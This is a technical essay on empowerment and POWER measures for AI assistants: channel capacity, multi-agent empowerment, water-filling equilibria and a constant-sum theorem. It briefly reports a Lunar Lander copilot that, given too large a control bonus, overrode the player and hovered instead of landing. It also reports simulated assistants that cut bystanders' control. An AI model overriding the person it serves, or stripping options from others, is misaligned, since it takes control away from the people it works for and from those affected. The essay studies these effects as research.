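# Rivalrous control: when an AI assistant's gain in one person's empowerment is another person's loss

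## Empowerment as a measure of control, and how two people's control can conflict

Control is rivalrous when a change that gives one person more control over what happens next leaves another person with less. An AI assistant can cause this without anyone wanting it to. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that works for a manager. It keeps reserving the scarce meeting rooms and good time slots for her, so the rest of her team can no longer plan their week. The assistant's job is to manage her calendar, and that job doesn't take into account the flexibility her colleagues lose.

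To say how much control the colleagues have lost, we need a measure that does not depend on knowing what each of them was trying to do. Much of the research on this problem uses empowerment, a quantity from information theory, which Claude Shannon developed to describe how much information an imperfect line can carry. Some researchers have also proposed that an assistant should maximize the empowerment of the person it serves.

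### Mutual information and channel capacity

Picture a sender, a receiver and a channel between them. The sender picks a signal X, and a signal Y, possibly a garbled one, comes out at the other end. Mutual information is the average amount that Y reveals about X. Its unit is the bit, which is the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Written out:

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y} p(x)\,p(y\mid x)\,\log_2\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}$$

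Here p(x) is how often the sender picks signal x, p(y|x) is the chance that y arrives when the sender has picked x, and p(y) is the overall chance that y arrives. Each term compares p(y|x) with p(y). If the two are always equal, every logarithm is zero and Y gives no information about X.

Suppose X is the position of a light switch and Y is whether the lamp is on. If the people in the house keep the switch up half the time, seeing the lamp gives one bit of information about the switch. If they keep it up nine times in ten, seeing the lamp gives only 0.47 bits, even though the wiring is the same, because an onlooker could usually guess the switch's position without seeing the lamp. If they never touch the switch, seeing the lamp gives zero bits.

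Channel capacity takes the sender's habits out of the calculation. It is the largest mutual information that any pattern of sending could achieve:

$$C=\max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

The switch's capacity is one bit, whoever lives in the house, and only the wiring can change it. If the lamp randomly does the opposite of what the switch is set to 11% of the time, the capacity falls to half a bit, although the switch still has two positions.

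### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), carried this picture over from communication lines to agents. The signal is a sequence of n actions, the channel is the environment, and the received signal is what the agent senses n steps later. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

$$\mathfrak{E}=\max_{p(a_t^n)} I(A_t^n;\,S_{t+n})$$

where $A_t^n$ stands for the n actions starting at time t and $S_{t+n}$ for the sensor reading at the end. An agent with a hundred possible actions that all lead to the same result has an empowerment of zero. An agent that can reliably produce two distinguishable results has one bit.

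Empowerment is measured as capacity rather than plain mutual information. Mutual information is symmetric, so a high value does not show which of two things influences the other. A thermometer reading, for example, carries plenty of information about the weather but does not affect it. Capacity is closer to what people mean by control because, as Klyubin and colleagues point out, it assumes that the sender can set the signal at will.

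Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv also tied the measure to perception. Their companion paper, *Empowerment* (2005), gives the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that you can make a particular neuron spike. That ability adds nothing to your empowerment if you never perceive the result. Researchers working on assistants have mostly dropped this condition and replaced the sensor reading with the state of the world, so that a person's empowerment is the most information their actions could carry about the state that follows.

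When every action has one certain result, the capacity can be calculated without searching for the maximum. The maximum occurs when all reachable outcomes are equally likely, so the capacity is log2 of the number of reachable outcomes. Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) use this rule in *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search*, but warn that counting the outcomes can take a lot of computation, since five possible actions per step give 5ⁿ sequences to check over n steps.

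Suppose nine cells form a three-by-three square, with a wall between the front row and the two rows behind it, and a door in the middle of the wall. A person in the front row has four steps, and at each step can stay put or try to move in one of four directions. That gives 625 sequences of actions, but they end in only nine different cells, so the person's empowerment is log2 9, or 3.17 bits. If someone parks a trolley in the doorway, the person can reach only three cells, and their empowerment falls to log2 3, or 1.58 bits. Each bit lost halves the number of outcomes the person can reach, so this loss of 1.58 bits leaves a third of them.

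The same numbers apply to one of the manager's colleagues. Suppose she has eight free slots for one meeting this week and may also decide not to hold it. She can choose among nine outcomes, so her empowerment is 3.17 bits. If the assistant reserves six of the slots, she has three outcomes left and her empowerment falls to 1.58 bits.

An agent's measured empowerment depends on what counts as an outcome. Klyubin and colleagues put an agent on an open grid, where it could reach 61 cells in five steps (5.93 bits). Adding a box that would not move slightly lowered the empowerment of a nearby agent, to as little as 5.86 bits, by blocking some paths. A box that the agent could push raised it, to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could also control the box's final position. But when they left the box's position out of what the agent sensed, the pushable box made no difference. Someone who builds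 an assistant must also decide what the state includes, and a broad definition can count outcomes that matter to nobody. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) formalize this objection as a theorem in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*.

### Effective empowerment

Empowerment describes what a person could do. It is calculated as a maximum over possible patterns of action, and the person may never follow the pattern that reaches it. This makes empowerment hard to estimate when training an assistant, because developers have records of how people do act but cannot try out every way they might.

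Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, therefore dropped the maximum. They named what remains effective empowerment: the mutual information between the person's actions and later states, under the behaviour that the person and the assistant really follow. In the notation of Yang and colleagues, for a person i, looking H steps ahead from state s,

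$$E_i^H(s;\pi_A)=I(A^i_{0:H-1};\,S_H\mid S_0=s)$$

where $\pi_A$ is the assistant's policy, the rule by which it picks its actions. Myers and colleagues add such terms up over time, with less weight on later ones, so that an assistant also scores by getting the person into a position where their actions will count for more later on.

Over a single action, effective empowerment can equal empowerment but never exceed it, because empowerment is the maximum over every way of choosing that action. Effective empowerment can also be much lower. In the house where the switch is up nine times in ten, empowerment over the lamp is one bit and effective empowerment is 0.47 bits.

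Most papers on assistance compute effective empowerment, and several, including that of Yang and colleagues, call it simply "empowerment". The two measures can differ when someone loses control. Suppose the colleague with eight free slots only uses Tuesday morning or Wednesday morning, with equal frequency. Her effective empowerment is one bit. If the assistant reserves the six slots she never uses, her effective empowerment is still one bit, but her empowerment falls from three bits to one. If she instead starts to vary her habits, her effective empowerment rises even though nobody has given her a new option. So steady effective empowerment does not show that someone kept their options.

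### Why anyone would give this to an assistant

Assistants are usually built to infer what a person wants from what the person does, and then help with that. An assistant can use empowerment without inferring a goal. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a robot that operates four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but the robot wrongly infers B, so its help is useless. A robot guided by the person's empowerment opens both B and C. It has no reason to open A, which is too small for the person, or D, which leads to the same place as C.

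They tested the idea on a grid where heavy blocks hemmed in a simulated person and the assistant could move the blocks. In the hardest layout, four blocks surrounded the person. An assistant that inferred the person's goal from a list of two candidates, including the true one, got the person there in all 100 trials, in 2.57 steps on average. Success fell to 50% when the list contained every cell on the grid, and to 55% when it had two candidates but lacked the true goal. In the failures, the assistant put a block on the real goal and the person waited beside it. The assistant learned nothing new from the waiting, so both stayed there until time ran out. The empowerment assistant succeeded every time but took longer, 4.8 steps on average, because it cleared space in general and did not head for any particular cell.

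Du and colleagues then had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft down to a marked site, with a software copilot that shared the controls. Successful landings rose from 17% to 33% when the copilot's training included a bonus for the player's control. The bonus was a rough stand-in for empowerment. It measured the spread of the lander's final positions over ten random continuations, so the result supports the intuition more than the exact quantity. When they set the bonus too high, the copilot overrode the player, who wanted to land, and hovered, because a hovering craft has more possible futures than a landed one.

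Myers and colleagues got the approach to work in richer settings, with a simulated partner in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. In the most cramped kitchen their assistant's team scored 91, against 69 with an assistant that acted at random and 5 with the earlier method of Du and colleagues. They also proved a link between effective empowerment and what people want. It assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states, that every state is reachable, and that the assistant looks far enough ahead. Under those assumptions

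$$\mathcal{E}^{1/2}\le \frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J}$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is effective empowerment, $\mathcal{J}$ is the reward the person obtains on average over the possible goals, and β describes how consistently the person picks better actions over worse ones. High effective empowerment thus guarantees some minimum of average reward. It guarantees nothing about the one goal a given person has, and Myers and colleagues are frank about this: a couple who have a child end up with fewer places they can go on holiday, and an assistant should not try to talk them out of it.

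Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) have since applied the method to language models in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They trained a coding assistant to write the predictable stretch of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred it to the baseline, and it made 38% fewer suggestions.

All three proposals assume a single human. Du and colleagues consider a person and a robot on a grid, and Ellis and colleagues consider a programmer and a text file that nobody else's work depends on. Myers and colleagues state the assumption explicitly and say that it amounts to empowering everyone other than the assistant as if they were a single agent. They add that a designer could just as easily choose one person to empower, and that this choice needs care.

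### Two people in one environment

A beneficiary is a person whose empowerment is included in the assistant's objective, and a bystander is a person in the same environment whose empowerment is not. The manager is a beneficiary and her colleagues are bystanders.

Gains and losses must also be measured against a baseline, usually a reference policy, meaning some other way for the assistant to behave in the same environment, such as acting at random or doing nothing. The choice of baseline can decide whether there is a loss. An assistant that leaves a person shut in a room causes no loss compared with an idle assistant, but it does cause one compared with an assistant that moves furniture at random and so sometimes clears the door.

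Suppose a beneficiary and a bystander each have a nine-cell flat like the one above, and there is one heavy cabinet that only the assistant can move. We count only where each person ends up, and the reference policy is to leave the cabinet where it is.

| What the assistant does | Beneficiary | Bystander |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the cabinet from the beneficiary's door to the bystander's door | 1.58 → 3.17 bits | 3.17 → 1.58 bits |
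| Moves the cabinet from the beneficiary's door to an empty corner | 1.58 → 3.17 bits | 3.17 → 3.17 bits |
| Moves the cabinet from a spot where it blocks both doors to an empty corner | 1.58 → 3.17 bits | 1.58 → 3.17 bits |

Only the first row shows rivalrous control. The other two show ordinary help, which leaves the bystander unaffected in one case and frees them too in the other. The beneficiary's column is the same in all three rows, so an assistant whose objective includes only that column has no reason to choose the corner over the bystander's door, even when the corner is free and just as near. Yang and colleagues found simulated assistants that reduced bystanders' control in this way.

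The gain and the loss in the first row are equal only because the two flats are alike. In the meeting-room case they can differ. The manager mostly gains reliability. Before, she could try for any slot, but someone else might have booked it first. Once the assistant has reserved it for her, her choice determines the outcome. Capacity goes up when a choice leads more dependably to its outcome, as it would for the lamp if someone repaired the wiring. Her colleagues, of whom there may be many, lose whole slots.

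Klyubin and colleagues motivated empowerment with examples that already involved rivals. They wrote that a high-status chimpanzee has more choice of mates, and that a player of the board game Othello should seek positions with more available moves. It is hard for one chimpanzee to gain high rank unless another loses it. But their formula has only one agent and treats any rivals as part of the environment.

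Rivalrous control can also arise without a bystander. The assistant in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) serves several people, and its objective combines the power of all of them. If two of them want the same room, the one who loses control is someone the assistant was supposed to empower.

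## Calculating one person's control while others act

Klyubin and colleagues' formula includes only one agent. When a second person acts in the same place, the outcome depends on both of them, but the formula doesn't specify what the second person does. Whoever runs the calculation has to assume how the second person acts, and that assumption can change the first person's calculated control from full to none.

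### Three ways to treat the other person

Suppose buttons at either end of a hallway control the same lamp, with Ana at one button and Ben at the other. The lamp starts off. At the same moment, each of them either presses once or does nothing. The lamp turns on if exactly one of them presses. It stays off if neither presses or if both do, because two presses cancel out. Logicians call this rule exclusive or (XOR).

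The simplest way to calculate Ana's empowerment is to assume that Ben never presses. The lamp then ends up on if Ana presses and off if she doesn't, so she has one bit of empowerment.

The calculation can instead average over what Ben might do, which treats him as noise. If he presses half the time, the lamp comes on half the time whether or not Ana presses, so she has zero bits of control. If he presses 5% of the time, she has 0.71 bits. If he presses every time, she is back to one bit, even though he is more active, because she can predict him and use her button the other way round.

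The calculation can instead suppose that Ana knows what Ben does. It takes the mutual information between her action A and the outcome S separately for each action B that Ben might take, then averages the results. This average is written I(A;S|B). Whatever Ben does, Ana's choice to press or not determines if the outcome is on or off, so she has one bit of control even when he presses at random.

The formula gives that last figure whether Ana learns of Ben's press before or after she acts, so the figure alone doesn't show that she can control the lamp. If she learns of his press beforehand, she can choose whether the lamp is on or off. If she learns of it afterwards, she can only work out what difference her own press made.

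For the lamp, the calculation gives the same answer whether it holds Ben still or takes his action as known. The two methods give different answers for a heavy door that opens only if both people push. The table assumes that Ben presses, or pushes, half the time whenever the calculation lets him act.

| Ana's control over | Ben held still | Ben averaged over | Ben's action known |
|---|---|---|---|
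| The lamp | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| The heavy door | 0 bits | 0.32 bits | 0.50 bits |

If Ben stands still, Ana cannot open the door. If she knows what he is doing, she has one bit of control over the door when he pushes and none when he doesn't. So assuming that other people stand still overstates Ana's control over the lamp and understates her control over the door.

Papers on assistance handle other people's and the assistant's actions in different ways, and sometimes a single paper uses more than one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues average over the robot's actions, weighted by how often its policy takes each one, and then find the human's best pattern of action given that average. Yang and colleagues define effective empowerment under the joint behaviour of the assistant, the beneficiary and the bystander. However, their training signal estimates the beneficiary's empowerment by simulating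 futures in which the bystander moves at random, although the bystander in the experiments plans a path to a goal. In the lamp example, random movement is the assumption that leaves Ana with the least control, so it isn't a neutral stand-in.

The choice also affects whether a change looks rivalrous, even when the wiring is the same. Suppose only Ana has a button, and an assistant then installs one for Ben. If the calculation holds the other person's action fixed, Ben goes from zero bits to one and Ana keeps her one bit, so nobody loses control. If each of them presses 11% of the time and the calculation averages over that, Ben rises from zero to half a bit and Ana falls from one bit to half a bit, which is rivalrous control. If each presses half the time, Ana falls to zero and Ben stays at zero.

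When two people act at the same time without warning each other, the closest estimate of what one can bring about comes from averaging over what the other actually tends to do. This requires a model of the other person's habits, which a developer may not have.

### A budget for a shared outcome

Ana and Ben each had one bit of control over a two-state lamp when the calculation held the other person's action fixed. They cannot both independently decide whether the lamp is on, so the two results cannot both be right when both people act.

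Suppose the outcome S has K possible values, and Ana's and Ben's actions A and B are independent, meaning that neither carries information about the other. Fix one pattern of behaviour for each of them and calculate both effective empowerments under it. Then

$$I(A;S)+I(B;S)\;\le\; I(A;S)+I(B;S\mid A)\;=\;I(A,B;S)\;\le\; H(S)\;\le\;\log_2 K$$

The first step uses independence. If A carries no information about B, then knowing A cannot make the outcome less informative about B, so I(B;S|A) is at least as large as I(B;S). The equality is the chain rule of information theory, by which the two actions together convey what Ana's action conveys plus what Ben's adds once Ana's is known. H(S) is the entropy of the outcome, the average uncertainty about it in bits. The actions cannot convey more information about the outcome than this, and an outcome with K possible values has at most log2 K bits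 of entropy.

The same argument applies to any number of people who act independently. If ten colleagues compete for one meeting room and the outcome is which of them gets it, their combined control is at most log2 10, or about 3.32 bits. That is at most about a third of a bit each on average, however well the booking system works.

The budget is an upper limit, and people can fall well short of it. If Ana presses half the time and Ben never does, she has the whole bit. If both press half the time, each has zero, although the pair together has the whole bit because their combined choices determine the lamp's state. If they press equally often, each can have at most about 0.21 bits, which happens when each presses roughly one time in eight.

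The bound doesn't apply to separately maximized capacities, because each maximum comes from a different scenario. Ana's one bit requires Ben to be still while she varies her presses, and Ben's requires the reverse, so although both figures are correct, they can't both hold on the same evening. Averaging over the other person's behavior only partly fixes this. If Ana and Ben each press 5% of the time, each has an empowerment of 0.71 bits given the other's habits, for a total of 1.43. Each figure measures what one person could do by pressing half the time while the other still presses 5% of the time. Their effective empowerments, which measure their control at their current pressing rates, are 0.17 bits each. An assistant that adds up separately maximized capacities can therefore credit people with more control than they could exercise at the same time.

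The calculation also depends on whether people act independently. *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents* (Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, 2012) studies a channel that works like a vote between two people, with a coin toss to settle disagreements. If both vote at random and independently, each person's vote carries 0.19 bits of information about the result. If they agree beforehand to always vote the same way, each vote always matches the result and carries one bit, for a total of two bits about a one-bit outcome. But neither person could have reversed the result alone, because changing one vote only leads to a coin toss. As with the thermometer, each vote carries information about the result without controlling it.

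The bound also requires that both people be scored on the same outcome. If Ana and Ben each have a lamp in separate rooms, each has one bit of control over their own lamp, and the sum is two bits. The budget now covers the four joint states of the two lamps, and neither person's actions reduce the other's control. So the budget makes two people rivals only where their outcomes overlap and the overlap has few states.

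### Where the multi-agent calculation came from

Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv worked out much of this for artificial agents, years before anyone applied it to assistants. In their 2012 paper they describe the environment as a "choke point": whatever two agents do, the effects must pass through the same next state before either agent can perceive them. They model this as a multiple-access channel, in which two senders share one receiver. The agents' possible shares of control, R_A and R_B, have to satisfy three limits:

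$$R_A\le I(A;S\mid B),\qquad R_B\le I(B;S\mid A),\qquad R_A+R_B\le I(A,B;S)$$

For the lamp, all three limits can be as high as one bit. Either person can have the full bit, but only if the other has none. The two can also divide it.

How Ana and Ben could divide the total depends on what they both know. As Capdepuy and colleagues point out, an agent cannot know what another does at the same instant unless both draw on a common source. So they define a second set of limits that replaces the other's action with the shared information, such as a rota. If a rota gives Ana the lamp on half the evenings and Ben on the other half, each has half a bit on average, compared with 0.21 bits when they behave alike without one. Capdepuy and colleagues prove that this kind of shared information cannot raise the total once the calculation sets aside what the rota already determined. It does widen the range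 of possible divisions.

In another example, two agents stand in a one-dimensional corridor, and each can step left, step right or stay. They cannot occupy the same tile. With two empty tiles between the agents, their combined empowerment is 3.17 bits, which is log2 of the nine possible pairs of moves. With one empty tile it falls to 2.92 bits, and when they stand side by side it is 2.5 bits. Side by side, the nine pairs of moves lead to only six arrangements, because several pairs end with one agent blocked.

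Collisions do not always reduce the agents' empowerment, though. If Capdepuy and colleagues remove the option of staying put, the total is two bits at every distance, one for each agent, even when the agents stand side by side and can collide. Suppose A is on the left and steps left or right while B moves unpredictably. Stepping left always takes A one tile to the left, and stepping right never does, so A's two moves lead to different results whatever B does, and A keeps its full bit. People can obstruct each other physically without losing control in the sense that empowerment measures, but in this example, adding the option of staying put was enough to make collisions reduce it.

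These results cover a single step from a fixed starting position, with both agents seeing everything. Capdepuy and colleagues say it is unclear whether the results hold beyond these conditions.

Their earlier paper, *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour* (2007), has agents that see less and move more. Two agents moved around an eight-by-eight grid whose edges wrapped around, and a move failed if their bodies would overlap. Each agent sensed its own position and between zero and six bits of the other's. Blocking each other and sharing information raised empowerment only in combination, and more shared information raised it further, though the values stayed below 0.02 bits. The measure used a single pattern of action for every starting position, and an agent alone in a wrap-around world is equally likely to end up anywhere, whichever way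 it steps, so its moves had a measurable effect only when they ran up against the other agent. Much of the gain from the other agent's presence comes from that set-up, so the result doesn't show that people gain control by getting in each other's way.

The 2007 paper's second experiment has a similar limitation. Capdepuy and colleagues varied the number of agents on a grid, let them move at random, and found that empowerment peaked at an intermediate density. But the agents could sense only how many neighbours they had in each direction. On an almost empty grid, a move hardly ever changed that reading, so they had very little empowerment although they were free to go anywhere. In a third experiment, 1,000 agents that each sought their own empowerment formed dense clusters, some with a ring of agents around them. Based on these results, Capdepuy and colleagues treat empowerment as a "non-zero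 sum" drive that could lead agents to cooperate.

### Several senders, each with a receiver of their own

Counting outcomes or collecting statistics for every combination of actions works on a small grid but becomes impossible for bodies that move continuously. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to calculate each agent's empowerment in that case. It treats the agents as an interference channel, in which several senders transmit at once, each to its own receiver, and each sender's signal is noise to the other receivers. The usual example is wireless transmitters that share the air (Hong and Luo, 2012, *Signal Processing and Optimal Resource Allocation for the Interference Channel*). In Shah and colleagues' version, agent n's signal is its sequence of actions and its receiver is its own future state. Capdepuy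 and colleagues used a single shared receiver, but here each agent has its own because it tries to control only its own future.

The calculation starts by asking what would happen if nobody acted. A simulation runs the system forward with every action set to zero, for a planning horizon of t steps. The method then measures how far a small nudge from any agent, at any step, would push each agent's final state away from that path. This is a derivative, and it replaces the real dynamics, which may be complicated, with a linear approximation near the path where nobody acts. For the effect of agent m on agent n it is

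$$F_t^{(n,m)}=\left.\frac{\partial x_t^{(n)}}{\partial u_{0:t-1}^{(m)}}\right|_{u=0}$$

where x is an agent's state and u its actions. Laid out in a grid, with a row for each agent whose future is at stake and a column for each agent who acts, these blocks form a matrix of who affects whom. The blocks on the diagonal hold each agent's influence on its own future. The others hold its influence on everyone else's. In a simulated flock of 125 birds, the typical size of these off-diagonal blocks fell from about 10⁻⁴ for the closest pairs to about 10⁻¹⁷ for the most distant, so the calculation could skip most of them.

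The sensor is a matrix C⁽ⁿ⁾ that selects which parts of agent n's future state count. In Shah and colleagues' experiments it selects a single angle, such as the direction a bird is flying in. The sensor determines what counts as an outcome, as the box's position did in Klyubin and colleagues' grid, and with several agents it also determines who is in conflict with whom. If Ana and Ben share an office, Ben's use of the thermostat adds to Ana's noise when her sensor covers the temperature, but not when it covers only the height of her own desk. Because the sensor covers only agent n's own state, a developer who wants a shared object like the thermostat to count has to include it in the state of each person concerned.

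Each agent then "probes", which means that it varies its actions at random in order to reveal how much they could convey. The method restricts probing to bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions and describes agent n's by a covariance matrix S⁽ⁿ⁾, which records how much the agent varies each action and which actions it varies together. A power budget P⁽ⁿ⁾ caps the total variation and stands for how strong the agent is. Everyone else's probing reaches agent n as noise, on top of the sensor's own noise S_z⁽ⁿ⁾:

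$$\Sigma^{(n)}=S_z^{(n)}+\sum_{m\ne n}C^{(n)}F_t^{(n,m)}\,S^{(m)}\,F_t^{(n,m)\top}C^{(n)\top}$$

Agent n's empowerment compares the spread of the sensed outcome when n acts with the spread that noise alone would cause:

$$\mathcal E^{(n)}=\tfrac12\log_2\frac{\left|C^{(n)}F_t^{(n,n)}S^{(n)}F_t^{(n,n)\top}C^{(n)\top}+\Sigma^{(n)}\right|}{\left|\Sigma^{(n)}\right|}$$

The vertical bars are determinants, which here measure the volume that the spread fills. Shah and colleagues use natural logarithms, while base 2 gives the result in bits. The sensor noise is necessary because an agent that could set a continuous quantity with perfect precision would have infinite capacity. The absolute number of bits therefore depends on how much noise the modeller assumes.

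### Water-filling and the equilibrium

An agent with limited power should put more of it in directions with less noise. Engineers call the exact rule water-filling. Each independent direction the agent can push in is like a section of a container's floor, and the section's height is the noise in that direction. The power fills the container like water, settling at one level, so it is deepest where the noise is lowest.

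Say Ana can push in two directions with noise levels of 1 and 3, and has a power of 4. The water level is 4, so she puts 3 into the first direction and 1 into the second, which gives her 1.21 bits of control. Ben's actions then raise the noise in the first direction from 1 to 5. The water level rises to 6, so Ana puts 1 into the first direction and 3 into the second, which gives her 0.63 bits. She has lost about half of her control, but she would have lost more if she had kept her old allocation.

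Her new allocation changes the noise that Ben faces, so he has to reallocate too, and then she does again. Shah and colleagues repeat this until nobody's allocation changes, a procedure called iterative water-filling. The result is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of behaviours in which no agent can raise its own empowerment by changing its own behaviour alone. Because all the agents' behaviours hold at once, the method calculates everyone's control under one joint distribution and does not count control that people could have only in separate scenarios.

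The procedure is guaranteed to reach a single answer only under certain conditions, for which Shah and colleagues cite another paper. The lamp is not a Gaussian system, but it illustrates what can happen otherwise. If both people start still and Ana responds first, her best response is to press half the time, which gives her the whole bit. Ben then has zero bits whatever he does, so he has no reason to change and the procedure stops. If Ben responds first, he gets the bit instead. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, and the order in which the program updates the two people determines who has control.

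With one dimension each, no water-filling is necessary and the formula fits on one line. Let Ana have power P₁ and Ben P₂, with sensor noise of 1. Each senses the sum of their own push, the other's push at full strength, and the noise. Ana's empowerment is then

$$\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{P_1}{1+P_2}\right)$$

and Ben's is the same with the two powers swapped. With P₁ = P₂ = 3, each has 0.40 bits. If Ana's power rises to 15, she has 1.12 bits and Ben has 0.12. Ben's own strength is unchanged. He lost control because Ana's larger pushes drown out his.

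How much Ben loses depends on how strongly he and Ana affect each other. The next table adds a coupling, which is the fraction of one person's push that reaches the other. It lists Ana's bits first and Ben's second.

| Coupling | Both with power 3 | Ana 15, Ben 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 and 1.00 | 2.00 and 1.00 |
| One half | 0.72 and 0.72 | 1.63 and 0.35 |
| Full | 0.40 and 0.40 | 1.12 and 0.12 |

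The top row also shows how much control each person would have if the calculation held the other still, or if each knew the other's push exactly and could subtract it. How the calculation treats the other person therefore changes the result by 0.6 bits out of 1 here, even before anyone gets stronger.

### What the method leaves out

Communication engineers also simplify by treating other senders' signals as noise. Hong and Luo explain that they do this because it allows simple receivers, and because nobody knows the exact limits for two senders when the interference is moderate. Annapureddy and Veeravalli (2008), in *Gaussian Interference Networks*, prove that when interference between two senders is low enough, treating it as noise achieves the highest total rate possible under any scheme. Hong and Luo report that very strong interference need not reduce capacity at all, because a receiver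 can make out the unwanted signal and subtract it. For two people in one environment, this suggests that treating the other person's actions as noise is reliable when they barely affect each other, but can exaggerate the loss when one dominates the other's surroundings in a way that is easy to read. Even then, reading the other person's effect after the fact is the weaker kind of knowledge, which would not have let Ana choose whether the lamp was on.

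The equilibrium also assumes that everyone probes as hard as their power allows. Ben's 0.12 bits reflect what Ana could do with a power of 15, whether or not she uses it. If she seldom acts, his control in daily life is closer to the full bit.

Shah and colleagues also treat other agents in two different ways. They calculate each agent's empowerment with the others as noise. But when an agent picks its next action, the program holds the others' actions at zero and chooses whatever leads to the state with the highest empowerment. That empowerment may be the agent's own or, in what they call the altruistic setting, another agent's. This method produced the contest between two linked pendulums, which the much stronger one won, and the flock that split into two opposing streams, so both results come from a mixture of two assumptions.

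The approximation is accurate only for small actions, and many of the ways an assistant might take control from a person are not small. For example, suppose the trolley is in the doorway of the nine-cell flat and the person is standing in a corner of the front row, away from the door. A slight push moves her as far as it did before, so the derivative there is the same with or without the trolley, and the method would show no loss of control. It works better for systems in which influence changes smoothly, such as the pendulums, than for doors, locks and bookings. Gaussian probing has a similar limit, because a person who can either book a room or not has only two options, with no continuous range between them.

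Finally, the method scores open-loop plans, which are sequences of actions fixed in advance, and looks only at the final state, but people watch what happens and adjust. Suppose Ben presses his button at random, and Ana may press hers once, a moment later. If she has to commit in advance, she has zero bits of empowerment over the lamp's final state, which is what Shah and colleagues' measure would give her. If she can look first, she can choose whether the lamp ends up on or off. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues instead use closed-loop empowerment, which lets each action depend on everything the person has seen so far and scores the whole path of states. It is never lower than the open-loop figure, and it gives Ana one bit.

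## Deciding whether control is really zero-sum

When an assistant raises one person's control and lowers another's, the situation is not necessarily zero-sum, because there may have been a way to help the first person without hurting the second. In the two flats, the assistant could take exactly as many bits from the bystander as it gave the beneficiary, but it could also have pushed the cabinet into an empty corner without reducing anyone's control.

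One theorem gives conditions under which several people's control must add up to a fixed total. It uses a measure called POWER, which is how well a person could do, averaged over many goals they might have. Unlike empowerment, POWER takes account of what people want.

### POWER for one person and for several

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, defined POWER for a single agent. Draw a goal at random from some distribution D, where a goal is a rule that gives each outcome a reward. Find the best reward the agent could get under that goal, then average over many draws. For an agent that makes a single choice a, this is

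$$\text{POWER}_D=\mathbb E_{r\sim D}\left[\max_a r(a)\right]$$

The full definition covers agents that act over many steps. It gives later rewards less weight and leaves out the reward for the starting state, which the agent could not affect.

Suppose the reward for each outcome is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others. An agent stuck with one outcome then has a POWER of 1/2, because that outcome's reward is 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose between two outcomes has a POWER of 2/3, and one that can choose among n has n/(n+1). The person in the nine-cell flat has a POWER of 0.9, which falls to 0.75 when the trolley blocks her doorway.

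These figures depend on the goals in D. If every goal in D is about the front row, where she already is, she loses nothing from the trolley. Turner and colleagues show that a distribution concentrated on one state can give that state the maximum POWER even if it is a dead end. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) similarly concludes that options cannot always be ranked by power without substantive information about the agent's final goals.

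In 2021 Stavrianos, whom Turner mentored, extended POWER to games with several players. In a Bayesian game, each player i has a type, t_i, which fixes what they want. Players know their own type and how likely each combination of types is. They all act at the same moment, and each player's reward depends on their own type and on everyone's actions. A strategy σ_i is a rule for acting given one's type, and σ_{-i} stands for the strategies of everyone except i. Write f_i(t_i, a_i, σ_{-i}) for the reward that player i can expect from action a_i, averaged over what the others might want and do. Then

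$$\text{POWER}(i,\sigma)=\mathbb E_{t_i}\left[\max_{a_i} f_i(t_i,a_i,\sigma_{-i})\right]$$

Like the lamp calculation, which averaged over Ben's habits, this holds other people's behaviour fixed and then finds the player's best response. POWER doesn't depend on the player's own strategy, so it describes how well someone could do against the others, however badly that person actually plays. In Stavrianos's example of a team project, your POWER is highest if your teammates do whatever you ask, lowest if they sabotage the project, and usually somewhere in between because they have aims of their own.

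### The constant-sum theorem

A constant-sum game is one in which the players' rewards add up to the same total, c, whatever they want and whatever they do. If c is zero, the game is zero-sum. Stavrianos proved that in any constant-sum game

$$\sum_i \text{POWER}(i,\sigma)\;\ge\; c$$

and that the two sides are equal exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, this time in rewards instead of empowerment.

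The proof is short:

$$\sum_i \mathbb E_{t_i}\max_{a_i} f_i(t_i,a_i,\sigma_{-i})\;\ge\;\sum_i \mathbb E_{t_i}\mathbb E_{a_i\sim\sigma_i} f_i(t_i,a_i,\sigma_{-i})\;=\;\mathbb E_t\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\sigma}\sum_i r_i(t_i,a)\;=\;c$$

The left side is total POWER. The inequality replaces each player's best action with the action they actually take, which cannot be better. Each term is then the player's average reward. Averages add, so the sum can move inside, where the rewards always add up to c. Equality holds only if no player could do better by acting differently, whatever their goal, which is what a Nash equilibrium means.

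In the proof, each player's POWER equals their average reward plus the reward they miss by not playing their best response. In a constant-sum game the players' average rewards add up to c, so total POWER exceeds c by the total reward the players miss.

The hallway lamp is an example if Ana wants it off and Ben wants it on. The lamp stays off if both press or neither does, so Ana wins if they make the same choice and Ben wins if they don't. This is matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1, so c is 0.

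| Ana shows | Ben shows | Ana's POWER | Ben's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | Always heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Always heads | Heads half the time | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Heads half the time | Heads half the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

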